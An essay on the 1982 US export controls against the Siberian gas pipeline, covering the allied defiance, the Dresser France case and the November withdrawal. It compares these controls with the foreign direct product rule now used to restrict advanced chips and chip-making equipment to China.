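# The 1982 Siberian Pipeline Sanctions as a Warning About Extraterritorial AI Chip Controls

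## The pipeline and the American controls of 1981 and 1982

In 1982 the United States used export controls to try to stop Western European companies from equipping a Soviet gas pipeline. Export controls forbid sending certain goods or technology to certain destinations without a government licence, and states normally apply them to exporters on their own soil. The American rule of June 1982 was extraterritorial, meaning it applied to the conduct of foreign companies outside the United States, including some with no American owner. Allied governments told the companies to deliver anyway, and Washington lifted the controls in November. This failure is relevant today because the United States now relies on a rule of the same type, the foreign direct product rule, to keep foreign-made chips and chip-making machines from China.

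### The gas deal

Soviet officials proposed the export pipeline in 1978. They first meant it to start at the Yamburg gas field in Siberia, then postponed that field and chose Urengoy, which was already producing. Hardt and Gold (1982), in *Soviet Gas Pipeline*, a brief for the US Congress, described a line of about 3,000 miles from Urengoy to the Western European gas network, with 42 compressor stations to push the gas along. It would bring Western Europe an extra 40 billion cubic metres a year and so triple Soviet gas exports there. Hardt and Gold listed the buyers as they stood in October 1982:

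| Buyer | Planned imports (billion cubic metres a year) | Position |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 10.5 | Agreed, for 25 years from 1986 |
| France | 8 | Agreed, for 25 years from 1986 |
| Italy | 8.5 | Government reconsidering, approval likely |
| Netherlands | 2 | Possible |
| Austria | 1.5 | Agreed, for 25 years from 1984 |

Firm commitments therefore came to 20 billion cubic metres, half of the planned flow. The Italian and Dutch volumes would have raised the total to 30.5 billion.

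The Soviet Union could not finish the line on time without Western equipment, and Western banks lent it the money to buy that equipment. Creusot-Loire of France, Mannesmann of West Germany and Nuovo Pignone of Italy won most of the compressor orders, and John Brown of Glasgow won some. All four depended on patents held by an American company, General Electric, for a crucial component. German banks agreed to lend 3.4 billion marks at a nominal 7.8 per cent. Hardt and Gold put the true rate at about 9.6 per cent, because the Soviet side was paying inflated prices for the compressors. That was still below the London interbank rate. French banks charged a subsidised 7.8 per cent on a loan covering 85 per cent of French sales, and also lent the Soviet buyers their down payment.

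Western European governments wanted the gas so they could buy less oil from OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, and spread their purchases over more suppliers. In a recession, the equipment orders mattered at least as much. Hardt and Gold estimated that equipment for this line and for the domestic Soviet lines might be worth $10–15 billion in the first half of the decade, with much of it going to steel and machinery industries that were short of work.

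Washington saw the same trade as a source of hard currency that Moscow could spend on Western technology, some of it useful to the Soviet military. The amount was uncertain. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated as much as $11.1 billion a year by the mid-1980s. In the memo *Pipeline Sanctions*, CIA director William Casey (1982) expected $15–20 billion between 1985 and 1990, or roughly three or four billion a year. The two estimates are too far apart to rely much on either, but even the lower one was far more than the $200 million of American business that Casey thought was at stake.

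The other objection was that Europe would come to depend on Soviet gas, which Moscow might threaten to cut off in a political crisis. Casey wrote that the first stage of the line would make Europe reliant on the Soviet Union for 20 per cent of its gas, and that the share could reach 40 per cent by the end of the century. Ten months earlier he had told colleagues that Soviet gas would supply only three per cent of Western Europe's energy. The 20 and three per cent figures are compatible if gas met about 15 per cent of energy demand. Casey used the three per cent figure to argue that the pipeline would do little to free Europe from OPEC, and the larger figures to argue that it would tie Europe to Moscow. West Germany claimed to have a nearly complete "safety net" of Dutch, Norwegian and domestic gas and standby fuels, but the other importers did not have one yet.

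Ronald Reagan's cabinet agreed that the pipeline was undesirable but disagreed about whether the United States could do anything about it. The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* of 9 July 1981 record the argument. Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, wanted to stop the project outright, and suggested winning over Britain, a possible source of compressors, with defence contracts for Rolls-Royce. Alexander Haig, the Secretary of State, answered that the Europeans had already heard the American objections and gone ahead. He added that Washington had just lifted its own embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union and could hardly ask its allies to give up their trade. Malcolm Baldrige, the Secretary of Commerce, sided with Haig, arguing that Japan was selling the Soviets pipelaying machines, that other companies could learn to make the compressors within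 three or four years, and that a strong position that failed would leave the United States weaker.

Baldrige's worry had a precedent. Perlow (1983), in *Taking Peacetime Trade Sanctions to the Limit*, repeats a story from George Ball, who was Under Secretary of State when the Kennedy administration pressed West Germany to cancel sales of wide-diameter pipe to the Soviet Union. A year or two later, the Soviet ambassador thanked Ball because the cancellation had forced his country to build its own pipe mills. Ball told the story in an article opposing sanctions, and the ambassador had good reason to play down the damage.

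Reagan raised the pipeline with European leaders at the Ottawa summit later that July but made no progress. By the end of the year the Europeans had signed most of the equipment contracts and the main German gas contract.

### Martial law and the sanctions of December 1981

On 13 December 1981 the Polish government declared martial law and imprisoned officials of Solidarity, the independent trade union. Reagan held the Soviet Union responsible and on 29 December announced sanctions that took effect the next day. One of them extended American controls on oil and gas equipment to cover refining and transmission machinery. The Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that President Carter had already placed energy-equipment licensing under the National Security Council in 1978 as a "flexible foreign policy tool".

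The word "licence" has two meanings in the pipeline dispute, which Brunsvold and Bagarazzi (1983) distinguish in *Licensing Impact of Foreign Policy Motivated Retroactive Reexport Regulations*. An export licence is a government's permission to send something abroad. A technology licence is a private contract that lets one company use another's designs and know-how, usually for a fee. The company that receives the know-how, called the licensee, may have no other tie to the supplier, whereas a subsidiary is a company that another company owns or controls.

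The December sanctions withheld export licences, so they bound American exporters. General Electric could not ship $175 million worth of rotors and other parts to the European turbine makers. A rotor is the spinning core of a gas turbine, and the turbines drove the compressors that moved the gas. Caterpillar had received permission to sell 200 pipelaying machines less than three weeks before the sanctions, and it could not deliver them. In February 1982 Japan's Export-Import Bank cleared Komatsu, Caterpillar's competitor, to complete a sale of similar machines. American companies complained that they were losing orders without any loss to the Soviets.

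No allied government had joined the embargo. The NATO states other than Iceland and Spain agreed with Japan on controls against the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Staunching the Technology Flow to Moscow*. CoCom dealt with strategic goods, and France did not consider pipeline equipment strategic. In late 1981 French officials changed an order for electronic systems to regulate the gas flow so that it excluded certain computer technology, then approved the sale and announced that they would not refer it to CoCom.

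In January 1982 the European governments promised not to undermine the American sanctions. West Germany's economics minister, Otto Lambsdorff, then told the cabinet that the promise covered only new contracts with an American company as prime contractor. On that reading, it did not cover General Electric's work, which was subcontracted under contracts from 1981. John Brown and Nuovo Pignone already had some General Electric rotors in stock. Alsthom-Atlantique, a French company that the state had recently nationalised, could make more under a General Electric licence.

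### The argument over foreign companies

Officials in Washington saw the gap within weeks. The CIA's copy of *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30 1981 Sanctions* (1982), a set of papers from several departments dated 2 February, describes two ways to close it. The United States could bar the foreign subsidiaries of American corporations from exporting oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, whatever the equipment contained. It could also bar exports of foreign products based on American technology, even if they had no American components. Specialists at the Commerce Department thought the December controls would not block or delay the pipeline without these extensions. They also expected strong allied objections and a slow loss of business as foreign customers learned to avoid American suppliers.

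The State Department opposed both proposals, at least for the time being. It was still asking the allies to adopt similar measures, feared a split in the alliance at a time of high unemployment, and called the legal authority over licensees "murky". The Treasury favoured any control that could be effective, with or without allied support, but it worried that courts in allied countries might make the controls unenforceable.

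Reagan held off on further moves in early 1982. At a National Security Council meeting about sending a mission to Europe, he admitted to having been careless and said that "Maggie Thatcher has made me realise that I have been wrong", according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *National Security Council Minutes*. James Buckley, an Under Secretary of State, led the mission in March. According to a Reagan Library cable from that month, Buckley told European officials that the President was delaying further moves until the visit was over, and pressed them on credit. Cheap loans had made it easier for the Soviet Union to buy the equipment, and it seemed that the allies might concede limits on future loans.

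By late May the State and Commerce departments wanted to let Buckley trade away the pipeline sanctions at a meeting in Paris. According to Casey's memo, the domestic departments except the Treasury agreed, while the Defense Department, Casey and Jeane Kirkpatrick, the ambassador to the United Nations, argued against it. Casey wrote that the sanctions could delay the pipeline and make it more expensive, but could not block it without an unforeseen "change of heart in Europe".

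The bargain failed at the Versailles summit of 4–6 June. According to Time's *The Shakeup at State*, the Europeans understood Haig to promise that the United States would make no further moves against the pipeline if they wrote a pledge on credit into the final communiqué. The communiqué contained only a vague promise to study restrictions. Brunsvold and Bagarazzi write instead that the United States did obtain an understanding that below-market loans would end, but that European leaders then made statements that convinced Washington they would ignore it.

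William Clark, Reagan's national security adviser, thought that Haig had misrepresented the President. Clark called a National Security Council meeting for 18 June, when Haig was due in New York to see the Soviet foreign minister. At the 45-minute meeting, Reagan decided to extend the sanctions to subsidiaries and licensees. According to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's archive record, only handwritten notes and a typed account of the President's closing remarks appear to survive, so the story of how Clark arranged the meeting comes largely from journalists' sources. Haig resigned soon afterward, and Perlow lists the handling of the pipeline as one of the causes.

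Reagan's public statement of 18 June 1982, as published by the Reagan Library, gives one purpose, "to advance reconciliation in Poland", where little had changed since December. The internal record points to other aims. According to Perlow, the administration's main concern had moved over the winter from martial law to East-West trade itself and the hard currency the Soviet Union earned from it. Hardt and Gold give the new control a narrower aim, which was to keep Alsthom-Atlantique from supplying replacements for the rotors that General Electric could no longer ship.

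### The rule of 22 June 1982

The Commerce Department issued the regulations on 22 June, effective the same day. They covered equipment and technical data for oil and gas exploration, production, transmission and refining. They required Washington's permission for each export to the Soviet Union rather than banning the trade outright, but since their purpose was to stop the trade, a company had little reason to expect permission. The regulations applied to foreign companies in three ways.

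The June rule applied first to re-exports, which are items sent from one country to a second and then on to a third. It covered the General Electric rotors already in Britain and Italy, so John Brown could not build them into turbines and ship them to the Soviet Union without American permission. The December controls had also mentioned re-exports, but Brunsvold and Bagarazzi explain that those controls left earlier permissions in place. The June rule withdrew those permissions retroactively.

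The controls also applied on the basis of ownership. Any "person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" now needed written authorisation to send the Soviet Union oil and gas equipment of any origin. The term covered American citizens and residents anywhere in the world, anyone in the United States, American corporations, and any organisation anywhere that one of these owned or controlled. Dresser France, a French company with a contract for 21 compressors, was covered because its parent was Dresser Industries of Dallas, regardless of where the compressors' parts and designs came from.

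The most far-reaching provision dealt with technology. It covered the direct products of American technical data, meaning goods that a foreign company makes abroad with that data, and it went one step further, to goods from a plant that was itself such a product. The goods did not need to contain any American part and the maker did not need an American owner. There had to be a link to the United States, but any one of three would do. *Comments on the U.S. Regulations* (1982), a paper that the European Communities sent to Washington in August, lists them:

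- American regulations had required a written assurance when the data left the United States, in effect a promise not to pass the data or its products on to the Soviet Union.
- A person subject to American jurisdiction had licensed the use of the data, or received royalties or other compensation for it, "regardless of when the data were exported" from the United States.
- The recipient had agreed, in the licence or another contract, to abide by American export control regulations.

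A company covered by the written assurance or by its own agreement had at least accepted the data on known terms. The licensing and royalty link required no such undertaking. It applied to any company using American know-how under a contract with an American firm, or even with an American firm's foreign subsidiary, since subsidiaries also counted as persons subject to American jurisdiction.

Suppose that Alsthom-Atlantique makes a turbine rotor in France, from French steel, for a compressor station on the pipeline. The company needs Washington's permission to ship the rotor from a French port because it is built to General Electric's designs, which makes it a direct product of American technical data for gas transmission machinery. The link to the United States is that General Electric, an American corporation, licensed the use of that data. The rotor is not a re-export, because it has never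 been in the United States, and the ownership provision does not apply, because the French state owns the manufacturer. The company needs permission whether or not it ever gave a written assurance or promised to follow American export rules.

Alsthom-Atlantique's commitments were older than the rule, but this did not exempt the company. The rule covered technical data "regardless of when the data were exported", so it applied even to designs that had reached France lawfully, years earlier, with no restriction attached. It also covered new shipments under old contracts, with no exception for those signed before June 1982 or even before the sanctions of December 1981. Alsthom-Atlantique stood to lose about $70 million on its contract for rotor kits. A Japanese oil and gas project off Sakhalin faced the same problem with a contract from 1974. Washington had recently been more lenient. The European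 Community pointed out that the American embargoes on Iran and on grain for the Soviet Union had both let companies honour existing contracts.

The rule was broad, but the Commerce Department estimated that it affected only about 13 licensees and seven foreign subsidiaries. It still threatened the supply of the compressors chosen for the pipeline, because their makers all relied on General Electric's technology. The administration expected a delay of up to two years. Edward Hewett, an economist at the Brookings Institution, told a Senate subcommittee in July that the embargo was unlikely to delay the pipeline significantly, since the Soviets could combine the turbines Europe could supply with smaller or newly developed ones of their own.

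The legal authority for the controls came from section 6 of the Export Administration Act of 1979, which allowed the President to restrict exports for foreign policy reasons. The administration did not rely on section 5, which dealt with national security and had its own standards and procedures. Section 6 covered goods and technology "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" and exports by persons subject to that jurisdiction, but Perlow found that Congress had not defined such persons in this act or in any other that used the phrase. The Commerce Department had therefore written its own definition into the regulation, and much of the regulation's reach depended on that definition.

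Section 6 also required the President to consider whether a control was likely to achieve its purpose, how other countries would react and how it would affect American exports, and to determine that reasonable efforts had first been made through negotiation or other means. In private, Weinberger and Casey had argued against the pipeline mainly as a danger to Western security. Legally, however, the June rule was a foreign policy measure concerning Poland, and the European Community, which considered it unlawful, pointed out that Washington had not invoked national security.

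## How the allies defied the controls and Washington withdrew them

Nephew (2019) writes in *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy* that European companies initially agreed not to supply the goods they had contracted for, and that the Reagan administration probably expected allied governments to do little more than complain. A company that sold to American customers or needed American parts stood to lose more by defying Washington than by breaking one Soviet contract. Allied governments changed that calculation over the summer of 1982 by ordering the companies to deliver.

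### The orders to deliver

Britain acted first. On 30 June, eight days after the American rule took effect, the trade secretary, Lord Cockfield, signed the *Protection of Trading Interests (US Reexport Control) Order 1982*. He made it under the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, which Parliament had passed after American antitrust suits over an alleged uranium cartel. An order under section 1(1) of the Act names a foreign measure that threatens British trade. The minister can then forbid people to obey that measure by issuing separate directions under section 1(3).

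Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher defended the order in the House of Commons the next day. One of her own MPs called the pipeline a profound mistake because the Soviet Union would spend the proceeds on arms. Thatcher (1982), in *Brussels European Council*, replied that many people would agree with him, but that the question was whether "one very powerful nation" could block existing contracts. She thought that doing so was wrong and would hurt American business, since foreign customers would stop buying from a country that might cancel their orders. Nephew dates the speech to the end of July and treats it as the start of open defiance. The date of the British order puts the speech four weeks earlier, so for most of July Britain had the power to forbid compliance but had not yet used it.

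Cockfield used it on 2 August. Hansard (1987), the official record of Parliament, lists directions issued that day to John Brown and three other companies, including British subsidiaries of the American oil-equipment makers Baker and Smith. Three more companies received directions in September and November.

By early August, France had also told its companies to honour their contracts, according to the CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* (1982). West Germany approved of the French action and said it had no power to stop its own manufacturer from delivering. Italy promised that the contracts would go ahead but had not yet issued an order. The political scientist Lisa Martin, on whom Nephew draws, calls this "negative bandwagoning", because each government that defied Washington made it easier for the next to do so.

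### Dresser France

Dresser France received contradictory orders from two governments. Its American parent, Dresser Industries, owned it through a company in Liechtenstein. According to *Dresser Industries* (Appleton, 1984), Dresser France had also licensed its compressor technology from the parent in 1976, so the June rule covered it through both its technology and its ownership. Creusot-Loire and a Soviet purchasing agency were buying its 21 compressors.

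The French government threatened to seize the plant and fill the order itself, then requisitioned the compressors under its power to take over private goods or services. Employees who disobeyed faced civil and criminal penalties. On 23 August Dresser Industries and Dresser France asked a federal court in Washington to stop the Commerce Department from punishing the French company. The court refused the next day.

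The shipment waited at Le Havre for three days while diplomats looked for a solution. On 26 August the freighter Borodine left for the Soviet port of Riga with three of the compressors. Two days later, the New Zealand newspaper the Press reported in *Ship sails for Soviet port, defying U.S* that the French industry minister, Jean-Pierre Chevènement, had taken legal responsibility for the delivery and warned Washington that reprisals could start a trade war.

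The Commerce Department asked its hearing commissioner for a temporary denial order within two hours of the ship's departure, and he granted it the same day without hearing from Dresser France. The order revoked all the company's American export licences and barred it from any transaction in goods or technical data from the United States, even those unrelated to the pipeline.

Most observers had expected this order but were surprised by a second one against Creusot-Loire, a French company that had not made the compressors. Lionel Olmer, an under secretary at the Commerce Department, said the company had "aided, encouraged and abetted" the shipment, and he did not rule out fines or criminal charges.

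On 7 September the commissioner narrowed the order against Dresser France to oil and gas goods and technology. The company said this hardly helped, because energy machinery was its main business. The department later also modified the order against Creusot-Loire.

### John Brown and the other manufacturers

By early October the Commerce Department had penalised six companies. Appleton gives the shipment behind each order:

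| Date of order (1982) | Company | Shipment |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August | Dresser France | Three compressors |
| 26 August | Creusot-Loire (France) | Its part in the same shipment |
| 4 September | Nuovo Pignone (Italy) | Two turbines with General Electric rotors |
| 9 September | John Brown (Britain) | Six turbines with General Electric rotors |
| 5 October | AEG-Kanis (West Germany) | Two turbines with rotors made under General Electric licence |
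| 5 October | Mannesmann (West Germany) | Its part in the shipment of the AEG-Kanis turbines |

Hardt and Gold described the penalty in these orders in October as a bar on American oil and gas equipment and technology. Nephew overstates the orders in writing that they banned the companies from commerce with the United States. Washington did not use the full cut-off it had briefly imposed on Dresser France. That would also have made other American exporters lose sales.

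Even the narrower penalty was serious for John Brown, which built its turbines around General Electric rotors. It had orders for 21 turbines, worth more than £100 million according to an MP's statement in Hansard (1982). That was about half the value of all British contracts for the pipeline. The company had warned that it might have to dismiss some or all of its 1,700 staff by the end of the year.

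Thatcher said in *TV Interview for BBC* that Reagan had scarcely believed her when she told him about the threat to jobs. She added that British companies would never have bid for the work if he had ruled out American technology before they signed, and that she felt "deeply wounded by a friend". A government export-credit scheme might have covered part of the loss.

The British direction obliged John Brown to ignore the American rule, but it could not make General Electric resume supplies. The pipeline contractors had ordered 120 turbines, and the CIA counted only 20 sets of American-made rotors already in Europe. Alsthom-Atlantique had a Soviet order for 40 more. Allied governments could therefore release the turbines that European companies could finish, but about half of the planned number still had no source of rotors. The original December ban on American exporters was delaying the equipment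 more than the June rule was.

### The legal contest

The European Communities set out their legal objections in August. International law generally allows a state to regulate conduct on its own territory and the conduct of its own nationals elsewhere. The Communities argued that the June rule satisfied neither test. The companies were making and shipping goods in Europe, and most were incorporated and had their registered offices there. The International Court of Justice had emphasised place of incorporation and registered office when deciding a company's nationality in the 1970 Barcelona Traction case.

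The Community also rejected the idea that goods and technology carry American nationality. It cited courts in Hong Kong and Antwerp that had refused to apply American jurisdiction to American goods once they were unloaded abroad. Some licensees had promised in their contracts to follow American export rules, but the Community answered that a private company could not waive its government's right to object.

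Another possible basis was the protective principle, under which a state may regulate conduct abroad that threatens its security. The Community said Washington had not claimed this justification, since it had issued the rule as a foreign policy measure. It added that the Export Administration Act itself restricted American companies from joining other countries' boycotts, so the United States was demanding that European companies obey a foreign government in a way that it would not allow its own companies to.

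The American government defended the rule in its answer to Dresser's suit. It argued that Congress had meant the Act to reach as far as the Trading with the Enemy Act, under which earlier regulations had covered American-owned foreign companies. It also argued that an American court had to follow the statute even if the statute conflicted with international law. In any case, the government said, a company's nationality depended on who controlled it. The president of the Dresser group's compressor business had testified that he could have told Dresser France to obey or disobey the French order.

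The government argued that licensed technology still belonged to an American firm and so remained under American jurisdiction. It also argued that private parties could not use a contract to limit its power to regulate.

Appleton found the argument about Congress persuasive but doubted that ownership determined a company's nationality. He saw some merit in the argument about licensed technology, though neither side had much precedent. France could also cite a treaty with the United States that treated companies formed under French law as French, according to *Dresser Industries, Inc. v. Baldridge [sic]* (1983), a note on the case from the American Society of International Law.

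On 17 September, the District Court in The Hague rejected the American position in *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV*. A French company had sued an American firm's Dutch subsidiary, which had cited the June rule as its reason for not delivering equipment bound for the Soviet Union. The court ordered the subsidiary to deliver and held that the protective principle could not justify controls on American subsidiaries abroad unless national security or the state's creditworthiness was at stake. The Treasury had worried in February that allied courts would make the controls unenforceable, and in this case a court did so without any order from the Dutch government.

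Dresser had less success in Washington, where it went back to court after the denial order. On 9 September Judge Joyce Hens Green of the US District Court for the District of Columbia refused to suspend the penalty. She ruled in *Dresser Industries, Inc. v. Baldridge* (1982) that the companies had not shown they were likely to win and could still seek relief from the Commerce Department. She also thought an injunction could seriously harm American foreign policy. She ordered the department to hold a hearing by 17 September.

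The department upheld its narrowed order on 1 November, and the court turned Dresser down again three days later. Neither ruling dealt with whether the United States had jurisdiction over Dresser France. The case became moot when Washington lifted the controls later that month.

### Grain and pipelaying machines

European governments also accused Washington of protecting its own exporters while asking theirs to make sacrifices. Reagan had campaigned against President Carter's grain embargo, lifted it, and refused to bring it back. He argued that the embargo had failed to hurt Moscow, partly because other countries had sold grain instead. Europeans made much the same argument about turbines. Thatcher raised the wheat sales in her BBC interview when she asked why Britain should break its contracts.

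Japan had a similar complaint. In 1981 Reagan asked the Japanese government to stop Komatsu from completing a sale of pipelaying machines to the Soviet Union, and the prime minister, Zenko Suzuki, agreed. Ten days later, according to Nephew, the Commerce Department licensed Caterpillar for the same kind of export. After the December sanctions blocked Caterpillar's sale, Komatsu took over the business, which Appleton values at $90 million. By October 1982 Komatsu had signed contracts for 900 machines. Washington lost some Japanese goodwill by licensing Caterpillar, and the American company still did not get the sale.

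### The withdrawal of November 1982

American business had opposed the June rule from the start. Leaders of the US Chamber of Commerce argued that it would damage the country's reputation as a reliable supplier and might be illegal. Appleton cites estimates that a successful embargo would have cost American industry $300–800 million in exports and cost foreign subsidiaries and licensees up to $1.6 billion. The lower American figure is well above the $200 million Casey had mentioned in his memo.

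Some members of Congress tried to overturn the controls. Their bill failed in September, and an amendment tied any removal of the sanctions to an assurance that the Soviet Union was not using forced labour on the pipeline. Nephew attributes much of the retreat to Congress and says it was preparing to reverse the sanctions. The bill's failure suggests that the pressure was weaker, and that the administration could see opposition growing but Congress had not forced it to retreat.

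George Shultz, who had replaced Haig as Secretary of State, sought an agreement with the allies to replace the controls. Talks intensified after NATO foreign ministers met at La Sapinière in Quebec that autumn, according to the SIG-IEP, the administration's interagency group on international economic policy. By early November Shultz had a draft under which the allies would sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied other sources of energy. They would also tighten the CoCom controls, work towards a common policy on credit, and consider whether to control more oil and gas technology.

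According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1982) for 9 November, Reagan's adviser Shultz thought this draft was a good agreement. He also had a reason to act soon, because the Soviet Union would eventually finish the pipeline, and sanctions still in force then would look like a failure. Baldrige, another adviser, expected the sanctions to lose their effect within a couple of years as companies found ways around them. He particularly wanted to lift the December ban because it kept General Electric out of a market that Alsthom-Atlantique could take instead.

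Weinberger said that, apart from the pledge on gas contracts, the draft was "an agreement to consider an agreement". He wanted to cancel the denial orders but only suspend the June rule until the allies had made firm commitments. Even the gas pledge had gaps, since several governments were asking for written assurances that deals already under discussion would not count as new. The allies had proposed a joint study of extraterritorial controls, but the American negotiator refused to include it in the agreement, so the legal dispute remained unresolved.

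Reagan announced the agreement in a radio address on 13 November and lifted both the December and the June controls. The denial orders ended at the same time, but older controls on equipment for oil and gas exploration and production stayed in place.

The allies disagreed about what they had conceded. France denied being party to any agreement, and Nephew writes that both the French and British foreign ministers described the withdrawal as a unilateral American decision. Thatcher was more accommodating, and in a written answer in Hansard (1982) on 18 November she welcomed the "successful conclusion" of the talks and promised that Britain would take part in the studies.

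The White House's *East-West Economic Relations and Poland-Related Sanctions* (1982), a presidential directive dated 29 November, supports the sceptics. It lists several allied commitments, but says Reagan had cancelled the sanctions "on the expectation of firm allied commitments" from the studies. Washington had obtained a temporary pause in gas contracts and a programme of further talks, and had given up the controls before it knew what the talks would produce. The stated purpose of the controls had been to advance reconciliation in Poland, where martial law was still in force.

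### The effect on the pipeline

The CIA had concluded in August that the Soviet Union would meet its gas commitments to Western Europe throughout the 1980s, with or without the sanctions. It expected the sanctions to delay the new pipeline by about a year, half the longest delay the administration had predicted. Deliveries would start in late 1985 and approach full volume in 1987.

The delay did not have to hold up the first deliveries in 1984, because existing pipelines had at least 6 billion cubic metres of spare capacity a year and could carry them. A shortage of turbines would also reduce the flow of gas less than proportionally. The CIA calculated that the new line could carry about 25 billion cubic metres a year, or 85 per cent of its designed capacity, well before it had all its planned equipment. This was more than Western European buyers had contracted for.

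The CIA thought that Moscow would most likely get its missing rotors from Alsthom-Atlantique. If that failed, Western companies might help to make rotors for a Soviet turbine of the same size. The last resort was to equip the line with Soviet machinery taken from domestic pipelines, which would have reduced the gas available inside the Soviet Union by as much as 30 billion cubic metres a year for a year or two. The controls could therefore have done real damage, but only if the allies had enforced them.

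Gas deliveries under the new contracts began in 1984, the year Soviet planners had set before the sanctions. The controls may still have delayed the new pipeline, since the CIA had expected Moscow to use older pipelines for the first shipments. At the November meeting, Shultz said that the sanctions had delayed the project but that the intelligence agencies disagreed about how much. Washington withdrew the controls too early for anyone to know what a longer embargo would have done.

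Some evidence suggests that embargoes pushed the Soviet Union to make its own equipment. Appleton reports that the country made no 40-inch steel pipe in 1961 but 600,000 tons a year by 1965, two years after the embargo on wide-diameter pipe. That fits the story the Soviet ambassador told George Ball, though Soviet production might have grown anyway. In 1982 Soviet factories were starting to produce turbines of 16 and 25 megawatts, the larger size matching the General Electric design. Engineers had already been developing them for a decade, but the sanctions gave Moscow a reason to speed up the work.

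The commercial damage was easier to see. European companies signed contracts worth $1.5 billion with the Soviet Union in the six months after the dispute, according to Nephew, while American companies found it harder to sell to European customers who feared another embargo.

Congress responded to that fear in 1985 by amending the Export Administration Act to protect existing contracts. The President could no longer use foreign policy controls to stop exports or re-exports under a contract signed before he told Congress he intended to impose the controls. The amendment also protected exports that the government had already licensed. He could override these protections only by certifying that a breach of the peace posed a serious and direct threat to American strategic interests, that interrupting the contracts would help remedy it, and that the controls would last no longer than the threat.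 The amendment would have covered most of the 1981 pipeline orders. It did not apply to national security controls.

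## How American chip controls reach foreign companies

The pipeline controls lasted five months, but the Commerce Department still controls goods made abroad with American technology, as their technology provision did. It does so under the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), which Washington has used since 2020 to limit China's access to advanced chips, the computers that contain them and the machines that make them.

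American regulations also cover foreign goods that contain American parts, but usually only when controlled parts make up more than 25 per cent of the goods' value. The FDPR has no such threshold.

### A test with three parts

Each version of the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) sets conditions on the type of foreign good, the American technology or equipment used to make it, and its destination or recipient. If a good meets all three conditions, the seller needs an American licence.

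Chipmakers can hardly avoid meeting the technology condition. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research or KLA, and most chip designers use software from Cadence or Synopsys, all of them American companies. The rule counts any equipment that is essential to production, including testing equipment, so a single American inspection machine can be enough. The reach of each version therefore depends mostly on the other two conditions, as the main versions show:

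| Version | Foreign good | American technology or equipment | Destination or recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security rule (1959, in its modern form) | Goods already under national security controls | Controlled technology or software, or a plant built on it | China, Russia and other listed countries |
| Huawei rule (August 2020) | Any good | Listed electronics, computing or telecoms technology, or plant equipment based on it | Huawei and its listed affiliates |
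| Advanced chip rule (October 2022) | High-performance chips and computers containing them | A similar list | China, and from 2023 many other countries |
| Chip-making equipment rule (December 2024) | Specified chip-making machines | A similar list, or a chip inside the machine that was made with it | China and other countries under American arms embargoes |

The 1959 version of the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) covered goods made from American technical data and bound for communist countries. Apart from exceptions such as the June 1982 rule, the FDPR remained narrow for decades because it covered only goods that were sensitive in themselves.

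In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for other firms, could still produce the chips Huawei designed, because they contained too little American content to need one.

In May 2020 the department extended the FDPR to goods made to Huawei's designs. Huawei could still buy standard chips that other companies had designed, so in August the department removed the design condition. The rule now covered any good made with the listed technology if Huawei was a buyer, intermediary or end user, or if the good would go into a Huawei product. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei in May and ended shipments in September.

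The October 2022 version of the rule applied whether or not Washington had named the buyer. Nvidia designs its AI chips in California but TSMC makes them in Taiwan, so a control on exports from the United States could miss chips shipped straight from Taiwan to China. The new version covered those shipments, as well as chips of similar performance that TSMC or Samsung might make for Chinese designers. Washington gave its allies no general exemption, but it allowed Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC to keep equipping their factories in China for a year.

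### The Seagate case

The best-known penalty under the FDPR concerned hard disk drives, which are much more ordinary than AI chips. Seagate, an American drive maker with factories abroad, kept selling to Huawei after August 2020. On 19 April 2023, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that Seagate's American and Singaporean companies would pay $300 million, the largest standalone administrative penalty in the bureau's history.

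Two of the three conditions were easy to establish. Huawei was the customer, and the Huawei version of the rule covers any good, including common computer parts such as hard drives. The disagreement was about the third condition, how Seagate made the drives. The bureau alleged that Seagate concluded the rule did not apply after examining only the last stage of manufacturing, when it should have examined the whole process. That process relied on equipment built on controlled American technology, which made the finished drives direct products even if they had no controlled American content.

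According to JD Supra, a legal news site, the bureau counted 429 occasions on which Seagate ordered or caused shipments, which involved about 7.4 million drives. The $300 million fine came to about $40 a drive. AnandTech's *Seagate to Pay $300 Million Fine For Supplying Hard Drives to Huawei* reports that the fine was roughly twice Seagate's profit on the sales, and that the company could pay it in quarterly instalments of $15 million over five years. Seagate also accepted several years of audits and a suspended denial order, which could take effect if it broke the terms.

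The law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) called this one of the first major enforcement actions under the FDPR. It is limited evidence of what the US government can do to a foreign company, because Seagate had its main American offices in California and settled without testing the rule in court. The behaviour of its two large competitors is more informative. They had stopped supplying Huawei, which made Seagate a "Key Strategic Supplier", and one of them, Toshiba of Japan, gave up the business without being penalised.

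### Allied controls and the threat of 2024

The October 2022 controls restricted chip-making machines from the United States and barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories, but they did not apply the foreign direct product rule to machines made by foreign companies. The Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron could therefore continue to sell most of their machines to China, while their American competitors lost business.

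ASML is particularly important because it dominates lithography, the process of printing circuit patterns on silicon wafers with light. Its most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch government had kept them out of China since 2019 by withholding a licence. Chinese chipmakers could still buy machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The better DUV machines can make fairly advanced chips if a factory repeats the printing steps.

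The United States reached an understanding with the Netherlands and Japan in January 2023, and both countries then adopted controls under their own laws. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chip-making equipment in July. The Netherlands began requiring export licences for ASML's more advanced DUV machines and some other equipment in September. Neither government named China in its rules, but Japan made exports to friendly countries easier.

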